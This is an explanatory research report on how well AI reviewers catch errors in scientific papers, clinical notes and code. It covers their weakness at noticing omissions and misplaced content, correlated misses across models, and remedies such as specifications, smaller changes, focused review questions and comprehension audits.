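AI reviewers find many errors that human reviewers overlook, including contradictions between distant parts of a document. They are much worse at noticing that something is missing or doesn't belong. This matters because AI is taking over much of the reviewing. He and colleagues found that AI now reviews more pull requests than people do at the company that doubled its output.

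### How an AI reviewer works

An AI reviewer is usually a general-purpose model with instructions to look for problems. The simplest kind reads only the work and sometimes the request behind it. A reviewing agent can also open other files and run programs. If a new web page lacks a login check, an agent could open the neighboring pages and see that they have one, but only if something prompts it to look.

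In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) gave their reviewing agent a problem report and a copy of the project with a proposed fix in it. The agent could read the files and write and run its own tests, but it had no internet access and couldn't see the tests used for scoring. It returned a pass-or-fail verdict, comments and a list of defects. Other AI reviewers return only a list of criticisms, or a corrected version of the work.

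### Errors planted in scientific papers

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system, GPT-5.5, found 71 of the errors for about 30 cents per paper, and the worst found 30. All the systems together found 93. Running the same model three times didn't find any more.

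The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. In one of them, Litvak had deleted a paper's statement that the authors had reported all their measures and all the data they excluded. Without that statement, a careful reader would wonder whether they had tried many analyses and published only those that worked, but none of the AI reviewers raised the question.

Litvak didn't measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments, or about 51 per paper, and the systems that commented most also tended to find the most planted errors. Some of the comments that didn't match a planted error may still be right, because the original papers had faults too, but an author would have to check them all to find out. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with papers from eight fields. The best system found 71.6% of the planted errors, and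 six models together found 83.3%.

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, did check for false alarms. They planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine learning papers, and had each system review unaltered copies too. The table shows the results for Skepthical, a reviewer they built that combines several models with separate checks of mathematics, numbers and citations.

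| Kind of error | Example | Found in astrophysics | Found in machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | The abstract contradicts the results | 82% | 84% |
| Numbers | Percentages add up to more than 100% | 80% | 91% |
| Mathematics | A sign in an equation is wrong | 74% | 78% |
| Citations | The paper reverses a cited study's conclusion | 47% | 53% |
| All | | 71% | 77% |

Many of the general and numerical errors were contradictions, such as a number in the abstract that differed from the one in the text. The results are therefore good evidence that AI reviewers can find at least one kind of whole-level error. GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions did about as well on the machine learning papers (81%) but worse on the astrophysics papers (61%).

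For most systems, fewer than 10% of the comments on unaltered papers were clearly false. But among comments about mathematics, 30% were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. AI models made most of these judgments, though, and a person checked the scoring of planted errors for only one paper.

How thoroughly an AI reviewer works depends heavily on its instructions. When Zubeldia and colleagues used a one-sentence prompt to ask the coding agent Claude Code for a referee report, it found 29% of the errors in the astrophysics papers. With detailed instructions, the same agent with the same tools found 61%. It also wrote and ran 21 scripts to check calculations, up from none. But unlike Skepthical, which had to read the cited papers, it still never downloaded one, although it could have. It found only 27% of the citation errors.

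### Missing information

Fox and colleagues tested omissions more directly with clinical notes. They took a complete note and made a copy with one fact removed, added or altered. An AI judge then scored both versions against the transcript of the consultation. Across eight designs, the judges gave the faulty copy the lower score in 79–94% of cases when a fact was added or altered, but in only 50–63% when one was missing, where guessing would give 50%.

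Omissions are harder to catch in real use, because a judge normally sees one note without a complete version to compare it with. None of the eight designs could reliably tell notes with omissions from complete ones under that condition. The patient-message experiment suggests that the difference between catching omissions and catching other errors is specific to AI, since doctors there missed both about equally often.

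Fox and colleagues think the question "Is anything missing?" gives a model nothing to check. They got better results by having the AI list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. One version of this method flagged 25% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of the complete ones. Another, which did everything in one step, flagged 37% and 6.2%. Both still missed most omissions and often failed when a fact missing from one part of the note appeared in another. The eight original designs ran without extended reasoning, so their scores may understate what current models can do.

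This method needs a source that contains the missing fact. Checking a doctor's note against a transcript can reveal that the note left out an allergy, but not that the doctor should have asked about pregnancy, because nobody mentioned it.

### AI reviews that scientists rated highly

The best evidence in favor of AI reviewers comes from *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026). In that study, 45 scientists judged whether each of 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals was correct, important and well supported. The criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and from three AI agents.

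| Reviewer | Correct | Correct, important and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer of each paper | 92% | 48% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 82% | 50% |
| Worst human reviewer of each paper | 79% | 36% |

The AI reviewers made more mistakes than the best human reviewers, but a larger share of their correct criticisms were important. One possible reason is that Kim and colleagues limited them to five criticisms per paper, while human reviewers made about nine on average. A reviewer who keeps only the five strongest points will have a larger share of important ones.

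The AI reviewers also did work that people often skip. About three-quarters of the papers came with computer code, and the agents could open it. In a paper on quantum physics, GPT-5.2 compared a formula with the code and found that readers couldn't tell which of two versions of the method the authors had used. No other reviewer of that paper had checked this. The scientist who rated the criticism was impressed and said that reading the code takes too long to do regularly. A mismatch between a paper and its code is an error in the work as a whole, and a person who reads only the paper can't see it.

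No human reviewer had raised about 26% of the AI reviewers' criticisms, and 82% of these were correct. They were somewhat less likely to be highly important than the criticisms that human reviewers had also made.

The scientists' comments also describe the AI reviewers' weaknesses. The most common was treating a field's normal practice as a flaw. For example, GPT-5.2 faulted a particle physics paper for not publishing details that the CERN laboratory normally keeps internal. Another was reporting something as missing when the paper contained it. Claude Opus 4.5 said an air pollution paper hadn't corrected for a known bias, although the paper described the correction and gave the equation. AI reviewers can also overlook real omissions.

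These models date from 2025, but newer ones don't clearly do better at this task. In a benchmark based on the same material, Claude Opus 4.7 raised 39% of the human reviewers' best criticisms, compared with 38% for Claude Opus 4.5.

### Whether something belongs

The least favorable result for AI reviewers concerns instruction files, which tell coding agents how to work on a project, such as which commands to run. No test can show whether such an instruction is needed or out of date, so someone has to judge it. In *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) collected 1,912 concerns that human reviewers had raised about these files in 446 pull requests. They gave three AI agents access to the whole project and had them review the same changes. Individually, the agents raised 3.9%, 3.2% and 1.3% of the human concerns, and together they raised 6.9%.

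The agents were especially bad at noticing content that should have been left out. People had complained 146 times that an instruction was trivial or added nothing, and the three agents together raised one of these complaints. They also raised none of the 38 concerns about invented content. One file referred to a folder that didn't exist, and an agent praised the file for how it handled that folder.

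Under the strict scoring, an agent got credit only if a human judge could quote a passage from its review that made the same point in the same direction. A valid point that no person had raised earned nothing. Yang and colleagues also didn't test how many of these concerns a second person would have raised. That share could be low too, since in the study of *Nature* papers one human reviewer made only 26% of another's criticisms. But an AI reviewer in that study made 27%, about seven times the best agent's share for instruction files, so strict scoring is probably not the whole explanation.

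Some of the failure came from cursory reviews. About a third of the reviews by Codex, the lowest-scoring agent, were shorter than 600 characters and didn't address the instructions. The results also don't carry over to ordinary code. Yang and colleagues cite one code-review benchmark in which individual tools found 20–32% of the known issues, and another in which the best tool found 73–77%.

Many of the missed concerns were important enough for authors to act on. Authors changed their files in response to 71% of the concerns that all three agents missed, compared with 55% of those that at least one agent raised.

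### Defects that reviewers describe and then approve

An AI reviewer can also notice a fault and let it through. Shen and colleagues tested three Claude 5.5 models on 90 fixes that AI agents had written for Django, a widely used tool for building websites. All the fixes had passed the project's usual tests, but stricter checks showed that 55 were wrong.

Claude Opus 5.5, the largest of the three models, accepted 37 of the 55 wrong fixes at its lowest effort setting and 25 at the highest one tested. It rejected two of the 35 correct fixes at each setting. In signal detection terms, its sensitivity (*d′*) rose from 1.1 to 1.7 with more effort, and its criterion (*c*) fell from 1.0 to 0.7. The model got better at telling wrong fixes from correct ones, but it still leaned toward accepting fixes. These values are rough because there were only 35 correct fixes.

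Across all models and settings, the reviewers accepted a wrong fix 290 times. In 111 of these reviews, the reviewer named the defect in its comments, so a team that looks only at the verdict would miss it.

Some of these approvals may have been reasonable. The stricter tests came from the official fixes and sometimes checked behavior that the problem report didn't mention. An AI model that compared the tests with the reports judged that 32 of the 55 wrong fixes failed on something the report may not have required. It found only six that clearly broke a requirement, and Opus at high effort accepted one of those.

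Even a lenient reviewer can be useful at 12 cents per review. If one in six incoming fixes (17%) is wrong, about 9% of those that Opus accepts at high effort will be wrong.

### Faster decisions in public projects

Records from public projects show whether AI reviewers save time, but not how many errors they catch. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.02 million pull requests in 207 projects that had gone from human review to AI review. In projects that adopted AI reviewers gradually, the time to a decision fell by 2.5 days per thousand lines of code. It fell by 4.5 days in projects that made little use of early AI reviewers but quickly adopted agents. Projects that had used early AI reviewers for almost everything saw no clear change.

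The reviews weren't better by the researchers' measure, which counts warning signs such as very large changes or missing descriptions. But most of the increase in warning signs came from one sign, which is triggered when the same reviewer checks at least half of an author's pull requests. An AI system that reviews everything will trigger it whether or not the system misses errors.

How people responded to the agents may matter more. When an agent commented first or several agents took part, the agents usually inspected the change and posted a summary, and a person then replied with one short comment. In one case, the person couldn't reproduce the bug but thought the change looked reasonable, and the project merged it. A pull request like this has both an AI and a human review on record, though the person may have added little to what the agent found.

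### When a second reviewer adds something

A second reviewer is useful only if it catches errors that the first one missed. The share of errors that get past both is

*m*₁ × *m*₂₍₁₎

where *m*₁ is the share that the first reviewer misses, and *m*₂₍₁₎ is the share of those that the second misses too. If the two reviewers' mistakes are independent, *m*₂₍₁₎ is just the second reviewer's usual miss rate. If they make the same mistakes, it is 100%, and the second review adds nothing.

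Of the 55 wrong Django fixes, Claude Opus 5.5 at medium effort missed 26, and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 at high effort missed 28. In total, 21 got past both models, compared with the roughly 13 expected if their mistakes had been independent. Haiku missed 51% of all the wrong fixes but 81% of those that Opus had missed.

The eleven systems that Litvak compared also tended to miss the same errors. If they had missed errors independently, the chance that all of them would miss a given error would be 0.29 × 0.34 × … × 0.70, or about 0.00015. At that rate, at least one system would probably have caught each of the 100 errors, but all eleven missed seven of them. The overlap doesn't necessarily mean that the models work alike, since some errors may be hard for any reviewer to catch.

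Pooling several reviewers still helped in every study that tried it:

| Material | One reviewer | Several reviewers together |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology papers (Litvak) | 71% | 93% (all systems) |
| Papers from eight fields (Nguyen and colleagues) | 72% | 83% (six models) |
| Wrong Django fixes (Shen and colleagues) | 53% | 62% (two models) |
| Instruction files (Yang and colleagues) | 4% | 7% (three agents) |

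These figures leave out the cost, which is that a pool of reviewers also combines everyone's false alarms.

A second review seems to catch more errors when a different model does it, but the evidence is weak. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two separate reviews by the model that had written the material found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a different model found 56.7%. But two reviews by the strongest outside model found nearly as many, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one.

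A weaker reviewer can make good work worse. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had one model write solutions to 116 programming problems and another correct them without running the code. When Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed GPT-5.5's programs, the share that worked rose from 71.6% to 89.7%. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's, the share fell from 91.4% to 82.8%, because GPT-5.5 repaired three programs and broke 13. The share didn't change when Claude reviewed its own programs, and no pair did better than Claude alone.

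AI reviewers also seem to agree with each other more than people do. Kim and colleagues compared every criticism by one reviewer with every criticism by another. The two criticisms made the same point in 21% of pairs from two AI reviewers and 3% of pairs from two human reviewers. Part of the gap comes from the AI reviewers' shorter lists, because two identical lists of four points would score 25% on this measure and two identical lists of nine would score 11%. But the AI reviewers came close to their maximum and the human reviewers didn't, so a second AI reviewer probably adds less than a second person.

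Several reviewers can also lack the same piece of information. Zietsman (2026) planted bugs in short programs and had AI models review them five times each. Claude found every textbook bug, such as a mistake in calculating leap years. Bugs that broke the rules of a particular industry were harder to find. One program mixed up the fuel reserves that jets and propeller planes must carry. Gemini found the error every time, but Claude stated that the wrong values were the official ones. Another program broke a medical coding rule that the cause of an injury, such as a fall, can't be the main diagnosis. Four models reviewed it, and none found the bug in any of the 20 reviews.

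Using a different model for review was enough to catch the problem with the fuel rule, but reviewers needed to be told the medical rule. Tests that explicitly checked each rule caught all the bugs, although whoever wrote them already knew where the bugs were.

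## Which changes to the work or the review help?

Researchers have tested only some of the proposed remedies in experiments: smaller code changes, the order of files, telling reviewers what to look for, and AI labels. Support for written specifications, evidence from the author, comprehension audits and project policies comes mostly from case studies, surveys or advice. Few of the experiments separate errors in the work as a whole from other faults, so even a remedy that worked in an experiment may do little about errors in the whole.

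### Rules that a machine can check

A program can compare every pair of parts, so contradictions between parts are the easiest whole-level errors to detect automatically. The graph program that checks settings and login checks works this way, but it relies on guesses about which pages need protection. A team can remove the guesswork by writing down that every page with customer records requires a login. An automatic test can then try to open each of those pages without logging in, and fail if any of them opens.

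A specification states in writing what software must do and which rules it must follow. In specification-driven development, people write the specification first and an AI model generates code from it. Alenezi says a specification covers what each function does, quality requirements such as speed, rules that no code may break, and how the parts connect. The model can implement the specification in any way, but automatic checks reject code that violates it. Some teams use the specification only to start a project, others keep it up to date alongside the code, and the strictest teams edit only the specification and regenerate the code from it.

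Alenezi cites company studies in which security defects fell by 73% with fixed security rules and time to market halved with specifications. Teams that adopt specifications probably change other habits too, so these figures don't show how much of the improvement came from the specifications. People have to write and maintain specifications, which Alenezi concedes isn't worth the effort for simpler projects. Checking against a specification also won't catch violations of rules that nobody wrote down, so a page with no login check can pass if the specification doesn't mention logins.

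Formal proof is the most thorough check of how parts fit together. Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check, accepts a theorem only if every step of its proof follows from the definitions, the basic assumptions or earlier steps. It therefore rejects a proof whose pieces are sound individually but don't connect.

Lean doesn't check whether the theorem is the one people wanted. Suppose someone wants to prove that there are infinitely many pairs of prime numbers that differ by two, such as 11 and 13, but forgets to require that the second number in each pair is prime. The statement then means only that there are infinitely many primes, which Euclid proved more than 2,000 years ago. Lean would accept a proof of that statement, but the proof wouldn't answer the original question. People still have to read the statement and its definitions, though these are usually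 much shorter than the proof.

The same gap exists in software, where a proof that only logged-in customers can open a page doesn't show that each customer sees only their own records. Nobody knows how to write "makes the main point clear" as a formal statement about a slide, so it can't be proved.

### Smaller changes

Limiting the size of a change reduces how much a reviewer has to keep in mind. In *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli had 50 developers, 46 of them professionals, review one small and two large code changes with planted defects. The developers found a significantly larger share of the defects in the small change than in the large ones.

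The researchers also measured working memory, or how much a person can hold in mind during a task. People with more of it were somewhat better at finding "delocalized" defects, which a reviewer can find only, or much more easily, by combining knowledge of several parts of the code. Working memory made almost no difference for other defects. Delocalized defects are similar to whole-level errors, so this is some of the best evidence that whole-level errors are hard to find because people can't keep all the parts in mind.

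In public projects, reviewers give each file less attention when a change is large. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) examined 330,343 pull requests and found that each additional file cut the odds of a given file getting any comment by about 8.7%. For example, if a file in a five-file pull request had a 30% chance of getting a comment, adding ten more files would lower that chance to about 15%.

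But the smallest pull requests didn't have the fewest bugs afterwards. The next change to a file was part of a bug fix for over 60% of files from pull requests with two or three files, 35% from those with ten, and over 59% from those with more than 20. The researchers suggest that very small changes give reviewers too little context. However, a file counts as buggy even if the later fix had nothing to do with the earlier change, and small pull requests may be more common in code that needs a lot of fixing. The researchers advise against aiming for ten files.

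Splitting a change leaves the same total amount of code to review. In *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (2018), di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues gave 28 developers about 100 lines of changes with three planted defects. Half of the developers got the changes in one pull request, and half got them in two, divided by topic.

| | One pull request | Two pull requests |
|---|---|---|
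| Defects found, out of 42 chances | 20 | 17 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 |
| Median review time | 13.9 minutes | 12.7 minutes |

Only the difference in false alarms was statistically significant. With 14 people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate effect on the number of defects found, but it gives no sign that splitting helped people find more.

Splitting a change could even make review worse. A change with 20 parts has 190 pairs of parts. If it is split into two changes of ten parts, each has 45 pairs, and neither review shows both parts of the other 100. For example, if one pull request adds a page and a later one adds the login system, each can look complete even if the page doesn't require a login. It is therefore better to split a change where few parts on one side depend on parts on the other.

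File order can also matter. In *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022), 106 developers reviewed five files, with one defect in the first file and another in the last. The researchers swapped these two files for some participants. One defect was a discount rule that left out customers at membership level 2, although the comment above it listed a 10% discount for them. The odds of finding this defect were 64% lower when its file came last. Position made no difference for the other defect, a missing command in a list of shipping rates. Review tools usually sort files alphabetically, so showing the riskiest file first would add no work for reviewers. But someone has to know which file that is, and another file would then come last.

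Less evidence supports limiting document length. A shorter report leaves fewer pairs to compare, but a strict limit can remove the caveat that would have changed the decision, as happened with the summaries of company filings. It would be safer to limit the main text and put supporting detail in an appendix, as long as the reader can tell which parts of the appendix matter.

### Evidence from the author

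The author can do some of the checking before the reviewer starts. Osmani (2026), in *AI writes code faster. Your job is still to prove it works*, recommends a "PR Contract" with four items:

- the purpose of the change, in one or two sentences
- proof that it works, such as test results or screenshots
- how risky it is and which parts AI wrote
- one or two areas where the reviewer should look closely

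Osmani argues that authors who can't fill in this framework don't understand their own change well enough to ask for approval. He says successful teams have converged on it but gives no data to show that it reduces errors.

The proof also has to address the right risk. A screenshot of the new page showing a customer's records proves that the page works, but a screenshot of what a stranger sees would reveal the missing login check. Many people stop at the first kind of evidence, even though a program can run without errors and still calculate the wrong thing. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026), 52.8% of scientists' accounts of how they check AI-written code mention running it to see whether it runs without errors. Only 7.5% mention comparing its output with a known result, and 2.8% mention a set of tests.

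In large organizations, the author may not have the necessary evidence either. Jarmak (2026) points out in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that neither the agent nor the reviewer inspects all of a very large codebase, so the evidence exists only if the surrounding system records it. For example, the system could log which tests the agent ran and on what data.

In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, the survey of 239 practitioners by Rahman and colleagues, most (61.1%) said they require more evidence for AI-written pull requests, while 27.6% said they require about the same and 11.3% less. They were also more than twice as likely to say they would block an AI-written change over remaining doubts (43.9%, compared with 19.4%). The table shows some of the other answers.

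| Answer | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of the risky behavior are enough to approve | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Reasoning through all critical cases myself is enough | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Would approve and document the remaining doubt | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Want a summary of what AI wrote and what a person edited | 11.7% | 35.6% |
| Want a statement that someone can explain and maintain the change | 16.3% | 33.9% |

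If these answers are accurate, passing tests may save the reviewer less work than the author hopes, because many reviewers want to reason through AI-written code themselves. Respondents were no more likely to want a named maintenance owner for AI-written changes than for other changes (12.6% compared with 13.8%), so they seem to care whether the owner understands the code, not just whether one is named.

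These habits are self-reported. The survey covered human and AI work side by side and included a question about what makes AI-written changes harder to approve, which may have encouraged people to report a difference. In the experiment with 385 developers, an AI label had no clear effect on what reviewers accepted. At the company that doubled its output, reviewers gave far more silent approvals as the volume grew. Reviewers who intend to block doubtful changes may not do so when many changes are waiting.

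Some experimental evidence supports asking authors to take responsibility for their work. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 study by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. But an author who doesn't know that customer pages need a login can sincerely promise to maintain a page without one.

### Reading with a question in mind

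Telling reviewers what to look for had the largest effect in any of these experiments. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) had 150 participants review code with two security faults: an error message that revealed sensitive information and an unsafe encryption method. Participants asked to focus on security were eight times as likely to detect such faults. Also giving them a security checklist did not significantly improve detection, even when it was tailored to the faults in the code.

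The instruction takes one sentence, but whoever writes it has to know which kind of fault to expect. Both faults were visible in the code, so the experiment doesn't show whether the instruction would help people notice something missing, such as a login check.

To catch omissions, a reviewer can list what the work should contain before looking at it. Otherwise the reviewer tends to check only what the draft includes. A doctor, for example, might check the advice about diet and not think of pregnancy. AI judges caught more omissions in clinical notes when they first listed the facts from the consultation. These studies did not test whether the same method helps human reviewers, because the checklist in *Less is More* covered faults present in the work, not omissions.

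Suppose the manager's colleague also mistyped one number on the slide. The manager first compares each chart with the sales data. Then she puts the slide aside and writes down what she needs to know to decide whether to keep the product: whether customers come back, how sales are going, and what dropping it would cost. She then looks for each answer on the slide.

| Item | Checking part by part | Starting from the decision |
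|---|---|---|
| Monthly sales | Correct | Useful, but secondary |
| Sales by region | One wrong number | Not needed |
| Website visits | Correct | Not needed |
| Repeat purchases | Correct | Should be the largest chart |
| Customers' ages | Correct | Not needed |
| Cost of dropping the product | Not on the slide, so not checked | Missing |

Checking the parts finds only the mistyped number. Starting from the decision finds three unnecessary charts, a main point that doesn't stand out and a missing cost, but not the mistyped number, which looks plausible. She needs both passes, and doing the second one first saves work because she doesn't have to check charts she will delete. That pass depends on knowing the slide's purpose, so a colleague who thinks it is for a general sales update might approve all five charts.

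Before reading the code for the web page, a reviewer can likewise ask who should be able to open the page. This gives the reviewer a reason to look for a login check, even though nothing in the added lines suggests one.

No experiment in these sources compares the two passes directly. The closest evidence comes from eye-tracking research that di Biase and colleagues describe. In an experiment by Uwano and colleagues, reviewers who spent too little time reading through the whole program before examining its details took longer to find defects, and a later replication had the same result. But reading through the code isn't the same as asking what it is for, and reviewers who read it through thoroughly may also be better in other ways.

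A slower method is to rebuild part of the work without looking at the original. A programmer who writes their own version of the customer page will probably add a login check and then notice that the AI's version has none. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 20.5% said they rewrite some of the difficult logic when reviewing AI-written code, compared with 11.1% for human-written code. Rebuilding uses up much of the time that AI saved, so it is worth doing only for the riskiest pieces. It also fails if the reviewer leaves out the same thing as the AI. None of these studies measures how many errors rebuilding catches.

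### Explaining the work back

Someone who can explain a piece of work has at least thought about how its parts fit together, and tools can make explaining it easier. *A Systematic Literature Review of the Use of GenAI Assistants for Code* (2025) describes an experiment with Ivie, a tool that shows short explanations next to newly generated code. Programmers using Ivie answered 90.2% of questions about the code correctly, compared with 65.0% for those using a chatbot. But an explanation of the code on the screen may not mention what the code lacks.

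In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues proposed making such explanations compulsory at companies that develop the most advanced AI. In a comprehension audit, independent auditors choose and study an important piece of research or software, then question the people responsible for it in a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, much like a thesis defense. The team can use AI to find and display its work, but not to produce answers. No one has to know everything, but for each important aspect, someone on the team must be able to explain the design, how the code behaves and why the team made its choices. The team doesn't have to explain an AI model's behavior beyond what the field understands.

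The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the company must pause any release that depends on the work until the team fixes the gap in its understanding. Repeated failures can suspend a unit's right to release anything and force it to withdraw earlier releases. The meeting follows soon after the team learns of the audit, to keep people from cramming. The result should not affect individual performance reviews.

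Auditors can't question everyone about everything, so the proposal relies on samples. If a share *p* of all contributions would fail, the chance that *n* random audits find at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If *p* is 25%, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding a failure. If *p* is 5%, they have only a 58% chance, and reaching 99% takes 90 audits. Random audits can reveal that a company no longer understands much of its own work, but they could easily miss one team that doesn't understand one critical system. Auditors can improve their odds by choosing work that shows signs of careless review.

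Bodkin and colleagues report no trial of these audits, which would need auditors with expert knowledge and months of access to the company's code. A team can also thoroughly understand and clearly explain a bad design. But a question such as "How does this page know who is asking for the records?" could quickly expose a missing login check, because the team would have to find an answer.

### Labels and project policies

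An AI label is easy to add, but it doesn't show the reviewer where a fault is. The label experiments found longer reading times in one case and no clear effect on decisions in another. A label could also lead reviewers to reject sound work.

Most of the project policies described earlier call for something beyond a label, such as human involvement. One study that Rahman and colleagues cite links such policies to more disclosure and longer review discussions. But the projects that adopted them may already have been more careful, and reviewers don't necessarily find more errors in a longer discussion. The policies also depend on contributors' honesty, because much AI use leaves no trace.

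Rahman and colleagues recommend that policies ask for evidence as well as disclosure. The person submitting the change should state which claims they checked themselves and which questions are still open. A note such as "I haven't tried opening this page without an account" would point a reviewer to the missing login check, although an author who thought to write that would probably have tried it.
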